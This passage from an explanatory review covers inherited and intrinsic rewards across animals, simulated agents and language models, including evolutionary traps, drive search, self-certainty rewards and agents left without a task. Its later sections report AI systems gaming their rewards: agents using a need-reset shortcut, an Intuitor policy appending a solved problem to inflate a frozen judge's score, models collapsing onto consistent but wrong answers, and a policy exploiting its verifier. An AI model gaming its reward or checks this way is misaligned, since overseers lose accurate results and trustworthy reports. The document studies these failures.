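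Long runs can bring a different problem, which Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo call shielding. If agents inherit good enough behaviour, they survive regardless of what their evaluation network rewards, so selection no longer removes faulty evaluations. The inherited reward can then deteriorate while the population still looks healthy. If the environment later changed and the agents had to learn something new, they would be learning from a faulty reward.

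Population size also affects how stable inherited behaviour is. *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes simulations at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which agents had no reward and no learning, and changed only by mutation between generations. Agents with good enough senses evolved to make long trips between food and water. In small worlds, useful behaviours could appear and then vanish through chance events or harmful mutations, while large worlds with tens of thousands of agents were more stable. An inherited prior can therefore be unstable across generations, even when each individual keeps its prior for life.

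### A search over innate drives

A designer can imitate selection by training agents with many different drives and keeping the drive that works best. Metoyer (2026) did this in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* with four needs: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. Each candidate drive is a list of twelve numbers, which set each need's weight in the reward, how much one event relieves the need, and how fast it grows back.

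The search stage took 1,560 training runs. Metoyer tried 120 candidates with an evolutionary search, which concentrates later candidates around the best earlier ones, and another 120 with a random search. Metoyer tested each candidate by training six agents, three on each of two tasks, then retrained the best three candidates from each search with new random seeds and kept one winner from each search.

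The final test included a task that neither search had used. The agent had to find a key in a side room, unlock a door and reach a target behind it. The table compares this task with UnlockPickup, one of the two tasks used in the search. Average success is the share of recent episodes that the agents completed, averaged over all of training.

| Reward added to the task reward | New task: average success | New task: runs solved | UnlockPickup: average success | UnlockPickup: runs solved |
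| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.004 | 0 of 20 | 0.003 | 0 of 20 |
| Novelty within the episode | 0.064 | 0 of 20 | 0.006 | 0 of 20 |
| Winner of the random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 | 0.294 | 3 of 20 |
| Winner of the evolutionary search | 0.457 | 4 of 20 | 0.349 | 8 of 20 |
| Needs designed by hand | 0.768 | 20 of 20 | 0.073 | 1 of 20 |

The drive from the evolutionary search clearly helped on a task it had not been selected for, but only 4 of 20 runs learned that task reliably, compared with all 20 runs using the hand-designed needs. On the new task, those needs responded only to picking up a key and opening the door that had been locked at the start, so the designer had in effect told the agent which events mattered. On UnlockPickup, where the needs responded to any pickup and any door, they did much worse than the searched drive.

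The searched drive rewards only the first door an agent opens in an episode, which Metoyer suggests could explain the gap on the new task. That task has several doors, so the agent may use up this reward before it gets to the locked one. Nothing in the search selected against this weakness, because both of its tasks involved a short sequence with one key and one door. The explanation is untested, and the hand-designed need for doors also grew back, which may have contributed to the gap.

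The same drive failed badly when the environment offered a shortcut. Metoyer trained new agents on the other search task, in which they had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and gave them an action, absent during the search, that reset all four needs without penalty. Average success fell from 0.829 without the action to 0.136 with it, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 of 20 to 4. Agents with no added drive averaged 0.286 on this task, better than agents with the searched drive and the shortcut.

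Metoyer had predicted this from the formula before training the agents. All the weights in the searched drive are positive, so a reset at the start of an episode yields 0.64, the most the needs can yield in the whole episode. The agents with the reset earned 0.637 per episode from their needs. As in Metoyer's earlier experiments, they pressed the reset less often than random agents (on 7.9% of steps late in training, compared with 14.3%).

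These agents also had a task reward, and Metoyer selected the drives for success at the tasks. The results therefore don't show how a reward-free agent would behave with the searched drive. With that drive, an agent could earn a reward for one pickup, one drop and one door in each episode, and after that only for new views.

### When a reliable cue becomes a trap

Metoyer concludes that a search can select only against the failures that occur during it. Natural selection has the same limitation. In 2002 the ecologists Martin Schlaepfer, Michael Runge and Paul Sherman described the consequences of this limitation as evolutionary traps. An animal in a trap follows a cue that used to lead to good outcomes. After a sudden change, usually caused by people, the cue leads to a bad outcome even though better options are available.

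Mayflies, a well-documented case, must lay their eggs in water, which they find by the horizontally polarised light its surface reflects. In 1998 György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics explained why mayflies in Hungary were laying eggs on dry asphalt roads, where the eggs die. Asphalt also polarises light horizontally, sometimes more strongly than water does. In their tests, mayflies were attracted to shiny black plastic, which polarises light in the same way, but not to shiny white plastic or aluminium foil.

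The mayfly's preference is stable in the sense that its reward rule hasn't changed. This stability keeps it in the trap, because it still responds to the same light in the same way. The road may even attract it more than a stream does.

Learning would help only if the animal experienced the harm in time to connect it with the choice. An adult mayfly lives for a few days at most and never learns what happened to its eggs. A bird that feels sick an hour after eating something poisonous has a better chance, because its inherited dislike of sickness can correct its inherited liking for the taste. Several fixed drives can therefore be safer than one, provided the change in the environment does not mislead all of them.

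### Do animals keep the same priors for life?

In the simulations, the inherited drive stays constant within each life, but real animals may be more flexible. In *Long-term environmental unpredictability increases social information use in zebrafish*, Sekulovski and Miller kept 80 zebrafish in tanks for three months. Half the tanks were stable, with a constant temperature, two fixed feeding times and the same ten fish throughout. In the other tanks, the temperature and feeding times changed every day, and the plants and companions changed every third day.

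Afterwards, the fish from the changing tanks paid more attention to other fish. The researchers also trained fish to expect food at one feeder and then let them watch other fish feeding at the opposite one. The fish from the changing tanks were more likely to choose the feeder where they had just seen others eat. This makes sense if information goes out of date faster in an unpredictable place.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they explored an unfamiliar tank, measured as time spent outside a shelter. Both explored more than they had three months earlier, perhaps because they were older or used to the test. So the changing conditions affected how the fish weighed different sources of information, but this test showed no evidence of a change in their general tendency to explore.

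The experiment is a limited test of whether priors are fixed. The fish were already three months old when it began, so it can't rule out a larger effect of early rearing. Only 50 of the 80 fish completed the test with conflicting information, 19 of them from the changing tanks. The researchers also moved fish between the changing tanks, so they couldn't treat each tank as a separate repeat of the experiment.

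A larger change happens earlier in life, when zebrafish reverse their preference for light. Capelle, Slangewal and Bahl (2025), in *Behavioral algorithms of ontogenetic switching in larval and juvenile zebrafish phototaxis*, found that young larvae swim towards light, but that within a few weeks, as juveniles, they swim towards darkness.

Capelle and colleagues used virtual reality and computer models to identify three parallel pathways through which the fish respond to light. One measures overall brightness, one compares the light at the two eyes, and one registers how the light at each eye changes over time. Larvae steer mostly by the comparison between the eyes and the changes over time, while juveniles rely largely on overall brightness. The fish may therefore keep the same pathways and change how much each contributes.

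If so, the preference changes as the fish develop, but the sequence of preferences may be stable, like the order in which the mice's new movements appeared. Finding out how far the timing depends on experience would take further experiments, such as raising fish under different lighting. Either way, a frozen prior that fits a larva for an hour in a tank could be wrong for the same fish a month later.

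### A reference that lasts or one that can be corrected

A frozen prior gives an agent a lasting standard of comparison, which is why the virtual zebrafish could keep earning a reward for mismatch. But because a frozen prior can't correct itself, the agent keeps measuring everything against the wrong standard if its model of the home environment was wrong from the start, or if that environment changes. A prior that learns can correct such errors, but it may not remain a lasting standard.

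The trade-off is easy to calculate for a prior that consists of one number $m$, such as the expected effect of a swimming stroke. Suppose the agent moves $m$ slightly towards each new observation $x$:

$$m \leftarrow m + \eta\,(x - m)$$

The rate $\eta$ determines how fast the prior follows a lasting change in the world and how much it fluctuates with noise in the observations when the world has not changed. The table assumes independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

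| Rate $\eta$ | Steps to make 90% of the correction | Standard deviation of the wobble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 2,300 | 0.02 |
| 0 (frozen) | never | 0 |

A slow rate is a good compromise in a noisy but otherwise steady world, because $m$ keeps returning to the true average and the wobble doesn't accumulate. The more serious problem is that an agent's behaviour determines what it observes. At any updating rate above zero, a fish that stays long enough in a cold corner of a lake will come to expect cold water, even though the lake hasn't changed. If it prefers what it expects, it has less reason to leave. This can cause real drift, which slower updating only delays.

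An adaptable prior therefore needs a way to distinguish a change in the world from a change in the agent's own habits. One solution is to keep the prior fixed within each life and update it between generations, so that survival and reproduction act as a check. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) tested a version of this in a simulated ecosystem. The animals had separate reward weights for eating, reproducing and collecting various items. The weight for pain never changed and served as a reference point for the others.

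Each animal inherited its weights from its mother, along with how much total reward to expect from each source by a given age. If a mother had collected more from a source than expected, her offspring inherited a slightly larger weight and a higher expectation for that source. If she had collected less, both were lower.

In Bailey's challenge, the animals began with a substantial reward for picking up useless coins. A few coins did no harm, but Bailey kept increasing the supply until collecting them left the animals too little time to eat and reproduce. The table shows how many populations survived.

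| Condition | Slower increase in coins | Faster increase in coins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No learning, fixed reward weights | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning, fixed reward weights | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning and evolving bodies, fixed reward weights | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning, updated reward weights | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Learning and evolving bodies, updated reward weights | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

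Learning with fixed weights delayed the collapse by roughly half but never prevented it, because the animals were still learning to collect coins. When mothers could pass on altered weights, the weight for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 in the surviving populations. These animals still picked up nearby coins but no longer neglected food for them.

The inheritance rule supplied variety among families, but it couldn't have achieved this by itself because it makes each family's habits stronger. A mother who collected many coins had offspring with an even larger reward for coins. This happened in some families, but heavy collectors had fewer offspring, and their lines died out.

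This scheme can still be too slow. When Bailey made the coins strongly poisonous, all 12 populations collapsed. Adaptation can also weaken a drive that an animal may need later. When the coins became mildly nutritious "vitamins", every population survived, and the weight for ordinary food fell from 0.3 to 0.04. If the vitamins then ran out, such a population would get very little reward from eating ordinary food. A fixed weight for food would have been less efficient while the vitamins lasted but safer afterwards.

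Another approach is to learn a prior during an early period and then freeze it, as Keller and colleagues did with their virtual fish. Similarly, goslings learn soon after hatching what to follow, and then keep following it. Learning the prior early lets it fit the actual environment instead of an ancestral one, but a mistake in that period can last. The goslings that the zoologist Konrad Lorenz raised in the 1930s, for example, followed him instead of a goose.

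A developmental timetable changes the prior later in life without making it depend on recent experience. For an agent with several drives, the reward could be

$$r_t = \sum_k w_k(\tau)\, r_{k,t}$$

where $r_{k,t}$ is the reward from drive $k$ and $w_k(\tau)$ is its weight at age $\tau$. A virtual zebrafish could have a positive weight for light in its first week and a negative one in its fourth. The designer fixes the whole timetable in advance, so the agent's habits can't distort it. The reward is also stationary if the agent can observe its own age.

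A timetable works only for changes that come at a predictable age, such as a larva growing into a juvenile. It also makes drift harder to identify. If a fish starts to prefer the dark in its fourth week, its behaviour has changed permanently in an unchanged tank, which would normally count as drift. To tell a scheduled change from drift, a researcher would need to compare fish of the same age that had spent different amounts of time learning in the tank.

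## Can a pretrained model serve as the prior?

The inherited drives of simulated animals consist of a few numbers, such as a reward weight for food or coins. A pretrained model can supply a much richer prior because it has learned from movements, pictures or text that people produced. Researchers now use recorded human movement to limit which behaviours an agent discovers. They also use models trained on text and images to identify situations that deserve attention, and train language models on rewards computed from the models' own answers.

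### Recorded movement as a prior over behaviour

Most of the behaviours that an unsupervised agent could learn in a body with many joints are useless twitches or falls. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati et al., 2025) therefore combines unsupervised learning with recordings of people. The result is a behavioural foundation model, a single pretrained network that can track a movement, reach a pose or pursue a new reward without further training.

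The network contains a family of policies, one for each vector $z$. During pretraining, which needs no task reward, it learns a summary $B(s)$ of each state and a summary $F(s,a,z)$ of the states that policy $z$ will reach after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The value of the action is $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. To obtain a policy for a new reward $r$, the user averages $B(s)\,r(s)$ over a sample of states and uses the result as $z$.

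This method alone gives little guidance about which policies are worth learning, and with poor data it tends to collapse to a few of them. Tirinzoni and colleagues add 8,902 motion-capture clips, about 29 hours of people walking, dancing and doing housework. A discriminator $D$ learns to estimate whether a state came from the recordings or from the agent. The policy then maximises

$$F(s,a,z)^\top z + \alpha\, Q(s,a,z)$$

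where $Q$ is the expected discounted sum of a second reward, $\log \frac{D}{1-D}$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull towards human movement.

If a pose is four times as common in the matching recordings as in the agent's own behaviour, an ideal discriminator gives it $D = 0.8$, so the reward is $\ln 4 = 1.39$. The reward is zero when the frequencies match and negative when the agent adopts the pose more often than it appears in the recordings. Although the reward changes throughout training, it always pushes the agent towards the pose frequencies in the recordings, which are fixed.

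Fifty people compared clips of this agent, called FB-CPR, with clips of TD3, an ordinary learner trained separately for each task. On 45 tasks defined by a reward, they judged FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%, but FB-CPR earned only 61% of TD3's reward.

*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports that FB-CPR scored 191.75 on one crawling task, while the plain method without human recordings scored 26.06. The FB-CPR figures come from the earlier study, however, so the recordings may not explain the whole gap. FB-CPR also relies on more than imitation. When Tirinzoni and colleagues removed the unsupervised term $F^\top z$, the agent got worse at both earning rewards and tracking movements.

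The prior is limited by its data, so FB-CPR performs poorly on movements very different from those in the recordings, including many on the ground. FB-CPR also gives the humanoid a repertoire of movements but no motivation to perform them, so someone still has to choose $z$.

### A model as the judge of what is interesting

A pretrained model can also act as a prior over rewards. An agent that follows learning progress may spend its time on trivial variations, such as collecting three pieces of wood, then four, then five. In 2023 Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman and colleagues introduced OMNI to address this. OMNI gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well and uses it to identify which other tasks would be interesting. The agent then practises the interesting tasks on which it is also making progress. MAGELLAN uses its language model to estimate progress and does not separately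 assess whether a task is interesting.

SENSEI, which Cansu Sancaktar, Christian Gumbsch and colleagues presented in 2025, applies the idea to images:

1. An agent explores with a disagreement drive and saves pictures of what it sees.
2. A vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, looks at pairs of these pictures and picks the more interesting one.
3. A smaller network learns to give each picture a score that agrees with these choices.
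4. A new agent explores for a combination of this score and disagreement among its world models.

In a simulated room with a desk, this led to more interaction with objects than disagreement alone did.

Disagreement fades as the agent learns, while the judge's score stays the same. Suppose the judge gives a blank wall 0.1 and a drawer handle 0.8, and disagreement starts at 0.5 for both. Disagreement alone gives the agent no reason to prefer the drawer, but the total reward is 0.6 at the wall and 1.3 at the drawer. Once the agent has learned everything about both, disagreement falls to zero and the totals are 0.1 and 0.8. The agent keeps getting a reward at the drawer and has no reason to leave, like the agent beside the heater. SENSEI gives disagreement more weight once the agent reaches an interesting situation, which encourages it to try new things there, but this can't help after the disagreement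 has gone.

OMNI avoids part of the problem because its judge is given information about what the agent has mastered, so its judgments can change. But both judges learned from human material and apply a human standard of what is interesting, which is an advantage for a household robot but questionable for a virtual fish.

### Language models that reward their own answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Training on mathematics usually rewards answers that match a known solution, which is an extrinsic reward. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replace it with the model's confidence. Their method, Intuitor, scores an answer $y$ to a question $x$ by its self-certainty:

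$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_{<t}$ is the text written before token $t$, and $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a model that gave both the same probability would score 0, and one that split its probability 90 to 10 would score 0.51. The formula doesn't take into account whether the answer is right.

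Training does improve accuracy early on. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on a separate mathematics test rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% after training with the correct solutions. Its accuracy on a programming test rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with the correct solutions produced no improvement.

A model can also compute its own reward from agreement among its answers. It answers a question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a point. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that this initially worked about as well as training on correct solutions. With more training, the model began to favor consistent answers over correct ones, and its performance could collapse. A model that gives the same answer to every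 question earns the maximum reward, much as an agent can avoid surprise by staying in a dark room.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards based on confidence or agreement. Under nearly all the settings tested, performance rose and later fell. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. When training failed, rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, and rewarding low entropy produced repetition.

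To find the source of the early gains, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it initially favoured. In the other three, the answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Greater confidence raises average accuracy when the favoured answers are mostly right. The pretrained model therefore provides both the behaviour and the standard used to score it during training.

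### A penalty for leaving the starting model

The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, much like the penalty for departing from a default policy. The training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and $\beta$ sets how much divergence costs. For a fixed reward, the best policy has a simple form:

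$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Outputs that were improbable at the start stay improbable unless their reward is large compared with $\beta$. This limits drift, but it can't make the reward correct. If a model initially gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, rewarding majority agreement reinforces the wrong answer.

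| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Wrong answer at the optimum | Right answer at the optimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

A heavier penalty keeps the right answer closer to its original 40%, but no value of $\beta$ raises it above that. The penalty applies equally to harmful and helpful changes, so a setting strong enough to prevent the damage here would also prevent most of the gain on a problem where the majority is right.

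A light penalty does little to prevent collapse. Moving entirely to the wrong answer raises the expected reward from 0.6 to 1. The divergence is $\ln(1/0.6) = 0.51$, so the penalty is only 0.0026 when $\beta = 0.005$. He et al. tried that value with majority agreement, and it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. They also saw more variation during training, which they attribute to conflict between the reward and the penalty.

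The penalty also fails to limit drift if the reference moves. With $\beta = 1$ and a frozen reference, the probability of the wrong answer in the example stops at 80%. If the current model becomes the new reference after every round, that probability reaches 92% after two rounds and 99.6% after five. He et al. prove that repeated updates of this kind converge to complete certainty, provided the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more probable. γ-Progress fails for a similar reason.

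Freezing is less helpful when the frozen model is the judge. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of Intuitor in which a fixed copy of the starting model scored the answers. After about 100 updates, the policy had learned to append an extra, already solved problem, which inflated its score while its accuracy collapsed. In the same comparison, training stayed stable when the judge changed along with the policy. A fixed judge makes the reward stationary but also gives the policy time to find and exploit a fixed weakness.

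### Why more problems can mean an earlier collapse

The number of training problems strongly affects stability. When He et al. trained a model for 600 steps, it stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. In another test, they chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model converged on those wrong answers, yet its scores on other mathematics tests still improved.

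They suggest that a model trained on a small set of problems can memorise individual answers without changing its general behaviour much. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had diverged about twice as far from the starting model as the one trained on 32.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more detailed explanation. In Ding's simplified model there are $N$ problems with two possible answers each, and $z_i$ measures the preference for one answer over the other on problem $i$. Training changes it at the rate

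$$\dot{z}_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2 \langle F \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $F(z_i)$ is the average push that majority voting gives to problem $i$, and $\langle F \rangle$ is the average of these pushes over all problems. The term with $1/N$ makes the model surer of its own favourite on each problem. The other term moves every answer in the same direction, because the problems share parts of the network, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly they share them.

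If different problems favour different answers, their pushes cancel at first, but chance then creates a slight imbalance. With three votes per problem, the imbalance grows as long as the model gives its most likely answers a probability below about 79%. With more problems, each one takes longer to pass that level, so the imbalance has more time to grow. In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and fairly uncertain starting preferences, collapse became likely above about 536 problems.

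Ding also trained a small network to compare sums of digits. A design that cancelled the shared push never collapsed, and adding the push back made it collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network, though Ding did not test a full language model. Predictions made from the network before training were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse.

Ding added a reward for keeping the two answers equally common across problems. This stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers now followed another pattern unrelated to the task.

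Newer safeguards are designed to catch errors earlier. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), one method, TTRL-Guard, intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. The survey notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers, so agreement among those answers does not independently guarantee that they are correct.

Self-checking works better where checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues had a model combine given numbers to reach a target, then verify its own expression. The reward's accuracy fell around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the verifier, but then recovered. A model already trained to follow instructions improved from just above 60% to more than 80%.

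### Language-model agents with tools and no task

A pretrained language model can also act with no further training. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models a persistent memory, a way to message a human operator, and the instruction "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and its closing note from each cycle became its input for the next.

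Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns:

| Model | Carries out a project | Runs experiments on itself | Philosophises about its own nature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one project, o3 designed a variant of an algorithm based on ant trails, wrote a program to test it and found four bugs by working through the code. In one self-experiment, Gemini incorrectly predicted its first action in the next cycle.

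Half the models showed the same pattern in all three runs. If each run's pattern had been drawn at random in the overall proportions, three or more models would have been this consistent only about 3% of the time. The differences between models are therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, although three runs per model is a small sample.

The set-up contributed to the consistency. Szeider used low temperatures (0 to 0.2), at which a model almost always writes its most probable next token, so runs with the same prompt tend to start alike. The prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", and the operator's replies sometimes steered it. In one run, the operator told Gemini that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it. Once a topic has started, feeding each note into the next cycle helps it persist.

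Ou (2026), in *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, describes an informal test with programming tools. Like Szeider's study, it found strong differences between models, though it was not a replication. Ou gave Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming model, a clean computer and let them choose their own goals for 42 rounds. After every fresh start, Claude built Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, and Codex built a to-do list app.

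The choice of project was stable, but the work did not stay useful, because by the end both programs were full of bugs and very hard to maintain. When Ou told Claude to spend roughly 80% of its effort on improving existing work and 20% on exploring, Claude developed the same theme in more depth instead of adding shallow features. One sentence of instruction changed how the behaviour developed without any change to the pretrained model.

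These agents don't necessarily explore well when they are free to do so. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents in text-based worlds for up to 100 steps and asked them to find out as much as possible. Agents that had trained on tasks often stopped early or kept returning to a few familiar things. Ye and colleagues improved exploration by preparing a list of places, objects and possible actions and rewarding agents for the share they discovered. This reward is extrinsic because the designers wrote the list.

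### A habit without a reward

Szeider thinks the patterns most plausibly come from training on human text and does not claim that the models are self-aware. Ou similarly treats each project as a sample from what is already probable under the model. On either account, the pretrained model is a prior over behaviour.

These results don't show that Claude has a drive to build the Game of Life. In both tests the models' weights stayed fixed, no rule scored the agents' actions, and nothing they did made similar actions more likely in later runs. Earlier training may have rewarded behaviour that led to these habits, but the agents did not receive that reward during the tests. They resemble the virtual flies after training, which could keep turning left under frozen policies without further reward.

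Intuitor has a drive in the stricter sense, because it computes a score from its own predictions and training changes the policy to raise that score. It is also the system that drifts. A frozen language model isn't learning, so its consistency is no evidence that the theme would survive training on a self-generated reward. Researchers could test this by training the task-free agents on such a reward and checking saved versions for drift. They would also need to vary the prompt's wording, since a preference that disappears when the word "exploration" is removed is largely a response to the instructions.
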